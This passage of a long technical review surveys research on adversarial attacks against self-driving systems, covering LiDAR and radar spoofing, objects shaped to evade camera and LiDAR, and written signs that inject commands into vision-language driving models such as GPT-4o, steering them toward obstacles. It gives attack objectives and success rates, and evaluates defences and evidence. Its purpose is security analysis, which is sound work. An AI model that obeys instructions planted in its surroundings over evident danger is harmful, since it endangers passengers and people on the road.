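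The physical evidence is limited. Hallyburton and colleagues put their laser behind a parked car and moved the false points nearer and further away, but the laser and the target LiDAR, an older VLP-16, were both stationary. The false points have to stay within a cluster about a metre or two across, so the timing randomisation in newer LiDARs would probably defeat the attack. Radar would also help, because it measures the real car's distance and speed directly, but the study did not include it.

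### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

The frustum attack does not interfere with the camera, whereas Cao and colleagues looked for one object that would fool the camera and LiDAR together. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects LiDAR. Changing the shape affects both sensors, because it moves the LiDAR points and alters the shading and outline in the image.

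The researchers started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. With full knowledge of the networks, they adjusted each shape in small steps until neither the camera network nor the LiDAR network detected it. The changes moved surface points by about 3 centimetres on average. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone no more suspicious than an ordinary one.

The researchers placed each object 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded scenes and counted the attack as successful only if both networks missed the object. No late-fusion rule can recover an object that neither network reports. The cone and bench succeeded in every scene, and the toy car in at least 91%. Random dents of similar size succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so most of the attack's success came from calculating the shape.

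Attacks computed for one pair of networks worked on other pairs about 75% of the time. However, the pairs were drawn from only two camera networks and two LiDAR networks, so many of them had a network in common. The result is therefore weak evidence that such attacks would work on an undisclosed system from another manufacturer.

The researchers tested different parts of the attack in three separate experiments:

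- **LiDAR on a real car.** The software missed a 3D-printed cube in 107 of 108 scans. It detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99.
- **Camera and LiDAR in miniature.** A small printed cone on a paper road escaped both networks from 18 of 20 positions. The ordinary cone escaped from only one.
- **Apollo in a simulator.** A virtual car travelling at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none.

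The attack succeeded at the system level in a closed-loop simulator test, but the group didn't test it with a real car driving towards a full-sized object with both sensors working, because it had lost access to its test car. Image filters and retraining offered only partial protection. The best filter reduced the attack's success rate to 66% on one pair of networks, and retraining the camera network reduced it to 69% on another.

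Cao and colleagues left out radar, which might have detected the cone. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by members of the TileMask group, describes a single type of cheap object that attacks camera, LiDAR and radar together. Two small objects of this type hid a car from the perception system of a real test vehicle. This contradicts the assumption that the three sensors fail independently. However, Khan and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack, so an outsider would first have to learn how the target car's networks work or find good surrogates for them.

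### How much of this has anyone tested?

Research on attacks against sensor fusion is still limited. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven examine attacks on fusion systems, and in some of those the attack manipulates just one sensor. Their catalogue of 20 attack methods mostly covers cameras, LiDAR and radar separately. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and even fewer cover varied weather and lighting.

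Papers also often propose fusion as a remedy without evidence that it would stop the attack in question, according to Khan and colleagues. For example, UC San Diego's *team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety* reports that mmSpoof's developers suggest cameras and LiDAR as a backup for radar. This is reasonable, but whether it works depends on how the car resolves disagreements between the sensors.

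Their own attack has a similar weakness. They propose aiming an infrared pattern at the camera while sending false pulses into the LiDAR, so both sensors report the same false pedestrian. They tested this only in simulation, by pasting a photograph of a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car further away.

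This result may be weak evidence about fusion. The software was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only network. The standard version would not have used the pasted photograph, so the false LiDAR points alone would have caused it to detect the pedestrian. The simulation also assumed that the attacker could create both signals perfectly. On a road, the camera's infrared filter would weaken the pattern, and the attacker would have to align the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds.

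### Relying on cameras alone

A car that uses only cameras has no LiDAR or radar to spoof, so false pulses, radio chirps and metal tiles do not affect it. Nor can a false LiDAR object override a correct camera reading and make the car brake, as happened with Apollo in the frustum test. If one sensor is enough to make a car brake, every extra type of sensor gives an attacker another way to make it brake.

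A car that relies only on cameras loses any independent check on them. A printed pattern that hides an obstacle from a camera would barely change the obstacle's LiDAR points, and a projected pedestrian has no solid body for a LiDAR to measure. More cameras help to measure distance, but they are a weaker check than a different kind of sensor because the same pattern can appear in all of them. Repeating stripes, for example, cause errors in stereo cameras because both lenses record them.

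LiDAR can confirm that a sign is there, but not that the number on it is 35, so McAfee's tape could still fool a car with LiDAR. Altered shapes can fool both cameras and LiDAR. None of these studies ran the same attack on a camera-only car and a comparable car with fusion, so they cannot show how much difference fusion makes in practice.

Considering only security, relying on cameras alone looks like a poor choice. Most attacks on LiDAR and radar signals require rare equipment and skill, although mirrors and metal tiles are cheap exceptions. Attacks on cameras often need only a printer or projector. Fusion does not stop every attacker, but it makes hiding a solid obstacle harder for someone who can fool only the camera, as long as the car does not need every sensor to agree before it brakes.

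Attacks on radar and fusion require a position on or near the road or access to a parked car. An attacker may need to know as little as the rough position of a nearby car, for the frustum attack, or as much as every detail of the networks, for the specially shaped objects. The equipment ranges from foil-covered plastic to radio hardware costing tens of thousands of dollars. One object can affect every susceptible car that passes, while a laser or transmitter usually targets one car at a time. In the strongest demonstration, two small objects hid a car from a real test vehicle's camera, LiDAR and radar together.

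## When does a perception error become a driving error?

A perception error changes how the car drives only if its effect persists through tracking, prediction, planning and control. Most of these steps can reduce or remove an error's effect, but tracking and prediction can also increase it. If every sensor briefly misses an object, the car may still react to it because the software keeps track of what it detected earlier. A false object may have no effect if it is too far away or disappears too soon.

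### How tracking and planning absorb errors

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its earlier movement and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In a simplified version with a fixed correction,

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

Suppose K is 0.3 and an attack shifts the measured position of a stationary object by 1 metre. One false measurement moves the estimate by 30 cm, and later correct measurements reduce this error. If the false measurements continue, the error after n images is 1 − 0.7ⁿ metres, or 51 cm after two images and 83 cm after five.

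Trackers also tolerate missed detections. In experiments for their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues used a tracker that starts following a sign after 4 detections and drops it only after 40 misses in a row, which takes two seconds at 20 images a second. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each image, independently of the other images, the chance of hiding it throughout a given run of 40 images is 1.5%. At 98% per image, the chance is 45%. The survey cites a 2020 estimate that even a 98% success rate against a detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

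The planner adds a margin of distance, so a car can detect a stop sign late and still stop in time. A car travelling at 40 km/h that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop. An attack that hides a stop sign at 60 metres but not at 30 therefore does not change where the car stops.

### Three attacks on a stop sign

Shen and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks, ShapeShifter (2018), RP2 and SIB, on a complete simulated driving system. RP2 and SIB were also used in the later test of four production cars. They ran each attack against the detector it was designed for, and the detector's output passed through tracking, planning and control. The virtual car approached the sign at 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), with ten runs for each setup. The table gives results at noon in sunny weather.

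| Attack | Speed | Sign missed within 10 m | Within 20 m | Within 30 m | Runs in which the car stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 10 mph | 91% | 79% | 67% | 0% |
| ShapeShifter | 25 mph | 100% | 88% | 69% | 100% |
| RP2 | 10 mph | 78% | 52% | 46% | 100% |
| RP2 | 25 mph | 62% | 42% | 44% | 100% |
| SIB | 10 mph | 75% | 57% | 47% | 100% |
| SIB | 25 mph | 77% | 66% | 59% | 100% |

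The RP2 and SIB attacks never made the car run the stop sign. ShapeShifter did, but only at 10 mph, even though it hid the sign in a larger share of images at higher speeds.

Braking distance helps explain this. The car drops a sign after two seconds without detecting it, and at 10 mph it covers 9 metres in that time. It doesn't have to brake until about 3 metres before the stop line, so the attack has to hide the sign continuously from about 12 metres to 3 metres away, where ShapeShifter works well. At 25 mph, the attack has to hide the sign from about 41 metres to 18 metres away, where the detector still finds it fairly often.

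When the software also took stop signs from a detailed map, ShapeShifter failed at 10 mph too. The results depend on the two-second limit. A tracker that dropped signs sooner would be easier to fool, and production cars that keep a sign in memory for at least a minute should be harder. The SIB result is less direct than the others because the researchers could not reproduce the attack and instead simulated missed detections at the published rates.

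Hiding attacks may still work despite these failures. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also found that existing hiding attacks did not affect how a complete system drove. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 paper attributed this largely to designs that ignored the vehicle's physical properties, such as its braking and steering limits and the position of its sensors. A new design called SysAdv took these into account and improved the success rate by about 70%. The attacks in Shen's simulator may therefore have failed partly because their designers had optimised them for single images.

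### How often do researchers test the whole system?

Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 attack and defence evaluations they examined (25.4%) included system-level tests. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. By comparison, system-level tests appeared in all the attack studies in a survey of drone security and in 94% of those in a survey of speech recognition.

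Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers on attacks against automated vehicles published from January 2017 to January 2024. The search returned 9,748 papers, but most were on other topics, so the 50 that looked relevant from their titles and abstracts are a better guide to how rare system-level tests are. Only 21 of those 50 attacked a neural network and also reported a failure of the vehicle itself. Eighteen of the 21 concerned cars and three concerned drones.

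Most of the 21 papers used simulators, and most assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the target network. Only four used a black-box attack on the network. System-level tests are therefore stronger evidence of what a perception error does to a car than of whether an outsider could cause the error.

### Following an error through the software

In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Zhang, Luo and colleagues survey 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. They use an error-propagation graph to trace each attack from a physical action, such as firing a laser, through the resulting errors to a consequence such as braking or a collision. Each link in the graph has a condition that must hold for the error to continue.

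Whether a perception error becomes a driving error depends on properties including its precision (how well the attacker controls it), its continuity (how consistently it lasts from one image or scan to the next) and its distance from the car. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of images gets at most a medium rating for continuity. Tracking can raise this rating to high by filling gaps. Prediction can turn an error at medium distance into a close one by extending a false movement into the future. Only a close error can cause hard braking or a collision.

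The survey's main example is a laser attack on LiDAR that creates a false car ahead of the victim. On the first path to a driving error, the software detects the false car and the planner brakes immediately. The attack works this way only if the false car is close, but a real car less than 5 metres away returns so many points that it is very hard to imitate.

On the second path, the attacker creates the false car further away and makes it move. The tracker tracks it as a moving vehicle, the prediction software extends its trajectory into the victim's, and the planner brakes to avoid the expected collision. The attacker no longer has to place points right in front of the victim, but has to keep the false car moving plausibly over many scans. On both paths, the false object must also remain after the software combines the LiDAR and camera detections.

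Zhang and colleagues consider the second path more feasible, but they did not test it with a laser. It would probably be difficult against newer LiDARs, which randomise their timing and so scatter false points. The graph is a structured expert judgement rather than a measurement. Two experts drew each graph by hand, and 15 security researchers then assessed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each aspect, but only 53% approved of the treatment of uncertainty.

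From the graphs, the survey draws eight findings about feasibility:

1. Sensor fusion is a major obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, but researchers tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against it.
2. Attacks lose precision outside controlled conditions, because weather, lighting and the attacker's limited knowledge all add uncertainty. One attack used the victim's own LiDAR data to calculate false satellite signals, and a remote attacker is unlikely to have that data.
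3. Some attacks work only if the error lasts. In a 2022 study of trajectory prediction, sustaining an error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.
4. The error usually has to be close to the car, where sensors record the most detail. One attack with physical objects hid things from LiDAR at 5 metres but weakened at shorter distances.
5. Simplified test systems can give misleading results, because complete driving systems contain extra checks and switch between algorithms.
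6. Some errors affect planning only indirectly, such as a misread sign, a delayed detection or a wrong prediction. These cause a collision or braking only in carefully chosen scenes.
7. Tracking and prediction can enlarge detection errors, but exploiting this requires high precision and continuity.
8. An error in the car's own position can spread to detection, prediction and planning, which all depend on it.

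Baidu's Apollo driving software illustrates the fifth finding. Researchers have attacked a neural network that Apollo uses to predict another vehicle's trajectory, but Apollo uses this network only when the vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths the vehicle's recorded path first, and may make no prediction if the vehicle is barely moving. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car made the attacked vehicle's software predict that the parked car would move, and the attacked vehicle braked hard. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car, so this attack would fail.

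### Small errors that grow

Zhang and colleagues also ran three small experiments on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. In the first, they switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's track and history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car no longer had a predicted path. This tracker discarded a car after half a second, whereas the one in the stop-sign test kept a sign for two seconds.

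In the second experiment, delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a fusion network miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The researchers inserted all three errors directly into the data and reported no success rates, so the experiments show how errors can grow but not how often an attacker could cause them.

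A delay can affect driving even if the software eventually detects everything correctly. SlowTrack, a 2024 attack that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include in their taxonomy, adds so many false boxes that the camera software falls behind. It had a 95% success rate in causing crashes, but it required direct access to the network's input.

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed pattern on a car's bodywork to cause a small perception error that the victim car's prediction software enlarges. As the victim drives past, its cameras record the pattern from a changing angle, and the detector places the patterned car a little further to one side in each image. The tracker registers these shifts as sideways movement, and the prediction software extends it into a cut-in, so a parked car could appear to pull out in front of the victim.

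To compute the pattern, the researchers maximise

Σ dₖ − λ Σ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

where dₖ is the sideways shift in image k, s is the desired increase from one image to the next, and λ sets the importance of steady movement. The first sum makes the shifts large. The second penalises uneven steps, which would look less like a vehicle changing lanes.

The main test used 120 recorded scenes, three camera-based detectors and two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. The researchers computed each pattern on four-fifths of the scenes in a category and tested it on the rest. Over three images, the average shift grew from 12 to 29 to 52 cm. If the images were half a second apart, that would be a sideways speed of 40 cm per second, which would add 1.2 metres over the next three seconds. The actual prediction networks produced larger errors, averaging 2.8 and 3.0 metres. The planners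 braked hard in 55.3% of tests with one combination and 62.2% with the other.

The 87.5% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from only eight scenes, and the researchers computed and tested the pattern on those same scenes. They also set a low threshold for "hard" braking, 3.0 metres per second squared, since Shen's simulated car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared for an ordinary stop sign.

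Patterns computed for one detector had little effect on others. The largest average shift in the final image was 13 cm on another detector, compared with 43 to 68 cm on the original one. An attacker would therefore need to know the victim's network or have a very similar one. The researchers also added the patterns digitally and chose scenes with suitable viewing angles, so they did not test whether a painted car would have the same effect.

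### Lane centring and the driver's reaction time

In lane centring, perception errors can affect steering directly because the software steers by the lane it detects. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021) used printed patches that resembled dirty road markings. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the patches caused steering errors that led the car off the road and into collisions. The attack changed only the road surface, but computing the patches required white-box access to the network.

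Lane centring normally requires a driver to supervise it, so the time before the car leaves its lane matters more than the size of the network's error. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and starts to head 2 degrees left. At 100 km/h, it moves sideways at nearly 1 metre per second and reaches the line in about 0.9 seconds. At 30 km/h, it takes 2.9 seconds. A driver who needs two seconds to notice and correct the error would be too late at 100 km/h but not at 30 km/h. The patches also look like ordinary dirt, so the driver gets no warning before the car starts to drift.

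### Rules that overrule the network

Some driving systems check a network's output before acting on it. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this protects them, using three unmodified driving programs (TCP, NEAT and Rails) from a public competition in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker knew the network that processed the camera images but not the rest of the program, and could only place a printed patch in the scene.

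Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. The researchers repeated the TCP test three times with the same result. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, and neither did one computed without allowing for changes in colour and lighting.

Steering the car off course was much harder. Wong and colleagues tried to make the car enter the opposite lane on a straight road and miss a right turn. The patches changed the direction the networks in TCP and NEAT chose, but the cars stayed on course. Both programs compare the network's planned path with the direction of the next satellite-navigation point on the route. If the two differ too much, the program steers towards the navigation point instead.

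When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the same kind of patch made the car leave its lane. In NEAT, the attack still failed, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands. It is a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), which calculates

steering = K₁e + K₂ ∫ e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here e is the difference between the desired and actual directions. The three constants K set how strongly the controller responds to the current difference, its sum over time and its rate of change. With suitable constants, a small or brief change in the planned path has little effect on the steering.

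The researchers also bypassed TCP's and NEAT's networks and set the direction to a constant left turn. With the navigation rules switched on, the cars still stayed in their lane. According to the researchers' analysis, TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. A driver made up of a single network without such rules would not have this protection.

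These rules check whether the car is going in the right direction, but they do not prevent an unnecessary stop. A rule that overrode braking would be dangerous, because the network might have detected a real pedestrian. An attacker who only wants to strand a robotaxi therefore has fewer checks to defeat than one who wants to steer it into another lane. The navigation rule also depends on an accurate position, which an attacker could corrupt with false satellite signals.

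### What simulators can and can't show

Simulators let researchers repeat dangerous tests cheaply and change one part of the software at a time. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000, which few university groups can afford. Wong's test of TCP with and without its navigation rule would also be hard to do on a production car because the code is secret.

To check their simulator's realism, Shen and colleagues printed a ShapeShifter sign and drove past it 20 times at 10 mph on a closed road, recording with a phone. The detector's confidence during these drives had an average correlation of 0.75 with its confidence in the simulator, and individual drives ranged from 0.62 to 0.80.

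This is reasonable evidence that the simulator reproduces how detection changes along the approach. But some of the correlation could come from the sign getting larger in both sets of images. The correlation also doesn't show whether the detector misses the sign in the same consecutive images in both sets, which determines whether the tracker drops it. The comparison covered one attack at one speed and did not test whether a real car would stop.

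Simulated lighting is another limitation. Daylight in CARLA washed out the colours of Wong's patches, so the researchers turned off lighting effects on them, whereas a real printed patch would have to work in sun and shade. Their results are therefore better evidence of how the driving software responds to a misled network than of how easily a printed patch would mislead it.

Recorded scenes look more realistic, but the car in them cannot react. This matters particularly for Ju's pattern, which depends on how the two cars move relative to each other. If the victim brakes, its cameras see the pattern from different angles than in the recording. The false cut-in might then disappear or continue until the car stops. Ju and colleagues measured braking only during the three attacked images, so their test can't distinguish brief braking from a stop that leaves the car stranded in the road.

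## Do end-to-end and language-model drivers open new ways in?

In a car with separate modules, engineers can insert rules between them, such as between the list of detected objects and the planner. End-to-end driving removes most of those places because one network takes in camera images, the car's speed and the next point on the route, and outputs waypoints for a conventional controller to follow.

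Some newer designs build this network around a vision-language model, which learns from images and text and can describe a scene in words. If the model also outputs a driving path, researchers call it a vision-language-action model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a prominent example. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network then uses the first network's internal results to turn random numbers, step by step, into acceleration and curvature values for the path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the prompt instructs the model to write its reasoning before it outputs the path.

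Cars on public roads already use parts of this approach. Tesla said in its early 2024 release notes for Full Self-Driving version 12 that a single end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that includes a vision-language component for rare and complex scenes. The attacks below targeted research models, general-purpose models and Alpamayo, not Tesla's or Waymo's cars.

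### Signs that give orders

An ordinary sign detector recognizes only a fixed set of signs, so it cannot read a handwritten notice. A vision-language model can, and the words may change its decision. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, was an early example of this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

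In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used readable signs to change a model's driving commands. Their main driving test used DriveLM, a system that prompts a model with a chain of questions about six camera images and ends with an action such as "brake". They ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5.

Simply holding up an order did not always work. When pedestrians were crossing, signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" failed to move the system from its decision to stop. The same word "Proceed" in different colours succeeded. The researchers therefore searched for the wording and colours π that maximise

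Σᵢ 𝟙[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = y* ]

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f is the model's answer to prompt p, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 for each image where the model's answer matches y*, and 0 otherwise. A second language model proposed phrases and refined them after each failure, and a search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour.

The signs made GPT-4o choose the attacker's intended action on 82% of street images that the search had not used, compared with 2% without a sign. The rate for InternVL was 51%, but InternVL chose that action 33% of the time even without an attack. The wording mattered more than the colours. When the attackers wanted the car to proceed, plain black-and-white versions of their phrases worked on GPT-4o in 66% of cases, and optimising the colours raised this to 84%.

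The attacker does not need the model's weights, but must be able to query the model and must know the prompt it receives. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents or leaks often reveal such prompts. They use "transferability" to mean success on new images, not on an unknown model. People can read the sign, so the attack might work on many models, but this experiment did not test that.

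For a physical test, the researchers printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera. A second robot car blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 88% of cases with a sign on the blocking car, 93% with a sign beside it and 4% with no sign. InternVL's rates were 54%, 42% and 17%. These figures measure the models' commands in response to photographs, not collisions. In the group's closed-loop test, a sign declaring an unsafe roof safe caused a simulated drone to land there in 92% of runs.

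GPT-4o's written explanations show that recognising a danger is not enough to avoid it. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified that the robot car could collide if it moved forward, then gave the sign as a reason to proceed. In another test, a false sign overrode a real stop sign. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and neither target was trained specifically for driving, so newer or specialised models may respond differently.

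A car cannot ignore text, because roadworks crews use temporary signs that drivers have to obey. It also cannot check who wrote each sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation. For example, the car should not proceed towards an obstacle, no matter who holds the sign.

Text might also do harm by delaying a decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for too long. A car would keep moving during the delay unless a separate system braked.

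### Corrupted commands from inside the car

The prompt is a second route for text, but a bystander normally can't reach it. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested corrupted prompts on two versions of Alpamayo. The attacker could change capitalisation, scramble words or add stray characters, but not insert a new instruction. These changes resemble errors that speech recognition and text processing can cause.

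In closed-loop simulation based on 50 recorded clips, the model received one randomly corrupted prompt at each step. An attack counted as successful if the car strayed further from its reference path than with a clean prompt, by more than a set margin over a sustained stretch. Attacks succeeded in up to 72% of drives, and collisions and departures from the road also became more common. The attacker did not need to know the network, but did need a way to alter text inside the vehicle. Simple rules that clean up the prompt prevented much of the damage.

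A passenger with a voice interface could try directly telling the car to drive unsafely. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tests fifteen unsafe instructions in closed loop, such as one to continue ahead while "ignoring other factors" as a pedestrian crosses.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found only a weak link between changes in Alpamayo's written reasoning and changes in its path. Either sometimes changed without the other. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found a similar mismatch by inserting false reasoning into another driving model, ORION. Text about accelerating lengthened the path ORION predicted, but in closed-loop simulation the car drove slightly slower than normal, at 6.35 instead of 6.45 metres per second. An attack that corrupts the explanation may therefore leave the driving unharmed, and a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the car is driving safely.

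### Patches that change the description

With older methods, it is harder to make a patch that changes what a vision-language model writes about a whole scene than one that changes an object detector's box or score. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that two earlier patch methods made GPT-4o report a non-existent stop sign in less than 2% of images.

Their own method is a transfer attack. It uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates and adjusts the patch to maximise

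Σᵢ similarity( φᵢ(patched scene), φᵢ(picture of a stop sign) )

where φᵢ is surrogate i's internal summary of an image. The patch need not look like a stop sign to a person, as long as it moves this summary towards that of one. It covers about 1% of the image, and GPT-4o helps to choose a plausible place for it.

On 992 street images, the patch made GPT-4o report a stop sign in 40% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 26% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 15%. When the researchers asked what the car should do next, 37% of GPT-4o's answers followed the false sign, compared with 18% for o3, an OpenAI model designed for longer reasoning. A patch-removal defence cut the patch's success rate on GPT-4o from 40% to 17%.

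These rates overstate the danger at the roadside because the method computes each patch for a single image, while a moving car records hundreds. The researchers also printed patches and photographed them in ten real scenes, without using a vehicle. The patches fooled each of four models in only one to three scenes. The researchers left out models trained for driving, which they considered too specialised for a general comparison, so their results are weak evidence about such systems.

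*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. The attack placed patches on a bus shelter near a crossing and on a motorway billboard beside a concrete barrier. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 74% to 76% of the images sampled during the approach, compared with 4% to 6% without a patch. The errors typically lasted three to four seconds, long enough to affect a planner.

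Fernandez and colleagues did not need the models' weights, but each patch took about 6,000 queries, so they needed a model they could query freely. They allowed for only slight changes in position and brightness when computing the patches, and they measured recommendations rather than crashes.

Other end-to-end planners are harder to fool with a patch. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches designed to work across many recorded scenes lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%. Direct changes to the image files badly degraded the same planner's performance, so it was vulnerable to adversarial input, but much less so to these patches.

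### A display that steers the car behind

A printed patch cannot change if the victim car does something unexpected. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Sun who designed the 2020 LiDAR attack) presents JackZebra, an attack that instead uses a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim. The attacker aims to lead the victim to a chosen destination without a crash.

Before the attack, the researchers compute a set of patches, each designed to produce a different steering angle. For each patch δ, they solve

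min over δ, max over b and s: L( y*, f(scene + b + δ, signals + s) )

The loss L measures how far the network's path is from the attacker's chosen path y*. The maximisation finds the changes b to the background and s to the navigation signals that weaken the patch most, and the minimisation improves the patch against them. The resulting patch should work in difficult conditions as well as average ones.

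During the attack, a rear-facing camera watches the victim. The software compares the victim's position and heading with the route the attacker wants, and calculates

steering correction = −k₁ · (sideways offset) − k₂ · (heading error)

It then displays the patch whose effect is closest to this correction. If the victim drifts left, the screen shows a pattern that steers it right. Because of this feedback, most of the hijacks succeeded even though only about three-quarters of the pattern changes moved the steering in the intended direction.

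The researchers tested 39 false routes in CARLA, with one to three junctions each, on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, a smaller end-to-end driver without a language model. Each model reached the attacker's destination on 34 routes. Across both models, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Heavy rain and reflected evening sun sometimes made the attack fail. The attacked car obeyed every red light but failed to make a proper second stop at two of five stop signs.

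Sun and colleagues call their main setting grey-box, but the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, which makes it white-box in the usual sense. They tested transfer on only four routes, between versions of TCP that use the same type of image-processing network. The attacked versions followed 79% to 100% of the false route. This suggests that an ordinary software update might not stop the attack, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work on a manufacturer's unknown network.

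The result for TCP also seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by Wong and colleagues, in which TCP's navigation rule kept the car on course even though the network was misled. Sun's group does not discuss that rule. Their version of TCP may have lacked it, or a screen that keeps adjusting may overcome the rule when a fixed patch cannot. Testing the attack with the rule on and off would settle the question.

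The physical test used indoor model cars, with a phone as the screen. The victim car was told to drive straight ahead. A "left" pattern turned its wheels 20.5 degrees left on average, and a "right" pattern turned them 10 to 13 degrees right. The test shows that a displayed pattern can influence steering through a real camera, but not that it can steer a full-sized car across a city. On a road, the attacker would have to stay directly ahead of the victim in traffic, and the victim's satellite positioning would still reveal each missed turn. An operator could treat repeated missed turns behind the same vehicle as a warning.

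### Brief disturbances and a detector

An attacker may not need to control every image. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the cameras of two end-to-end drivers in CARLA, either continuously or at intervals. They simulated blur from sound and coloured bands from radio interference, and added false objects directly to the image data. The attacker could not query or inspect the driving network, and the other sensors worked normally.

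The simulator's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table shows some of the results, at 20 images a second.

| Disturbance | Images affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
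| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every image | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Strong radio interference | Every image | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong radio interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong radio interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur severely impaired both drivers, and blurring fewer than two images a second still hurt Transfuser. The results for interference are much less consistent. Interfuser scored higher in some attacked runs than without an attack, because it normally drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the tests used a single 1.1-kilometre route, so chance encounters with traffic could explain much of the variation. The study shows that brief disturbances can cause crashes, but it can't establish how often they do. It also doesn't address how hard it is to produce the blur with sound from the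 roadside.

The same study presents a detector, also called AD². It compares the overlapping views of three cameras and looks for sudden changes between consecutive images, without needing access to the driving network. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. But the samples contained the same three kinds of attack as the training data, and the attackers did not try to evade the detector.

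The perfect score also does not rule out a high rate of false alarms. If a detector raises none in 1,780 undisturbed samples, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could stop safely after an alarm, but a driverless car would need a much lower false-alarm rate to do this automatically.

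### Fewer checks, more context

A language model's knowledge of the world could help a car reject an odd sign, such as a stop sign on an advertisement, because the model can take the surroundings into account. A conventional detector may recognise the same sign but has no concept of advertising. In the CHAI test, the pedestrians did outweigh two plain signs. A conventional computed patch had little effect in the group's drone test, changing the landing decision only 10% of the time even when it covered 5.5% of the image and was made with full knowledge of the model.

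But context does not guarantee robustness. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested LMDrive, a language-model driver, in eight simulated scenes with misleading features that affect lane perception. LMDrive failed in 77.5% of runs with these illusions and 11.25% of runs without them. GPT-4o's failure is more worrying because it noted the risk of a collision but gave more weight to the sign and proceeded.

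Developers can combine context with fixed rules. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits the network's actions, and Sahu's group credits it with reducing the damage from the attacks. However, the controller also made Interfuser too cautious to finish the route in normal conditions. A rule against driving into a measured obstacle would also block the most dangerous CHAI commands, provided that the measurement did not come from the same misled model. Such a rule would help less against JackZebra, which leads the car along legal roads, or against a sign that only tells the car to stop.

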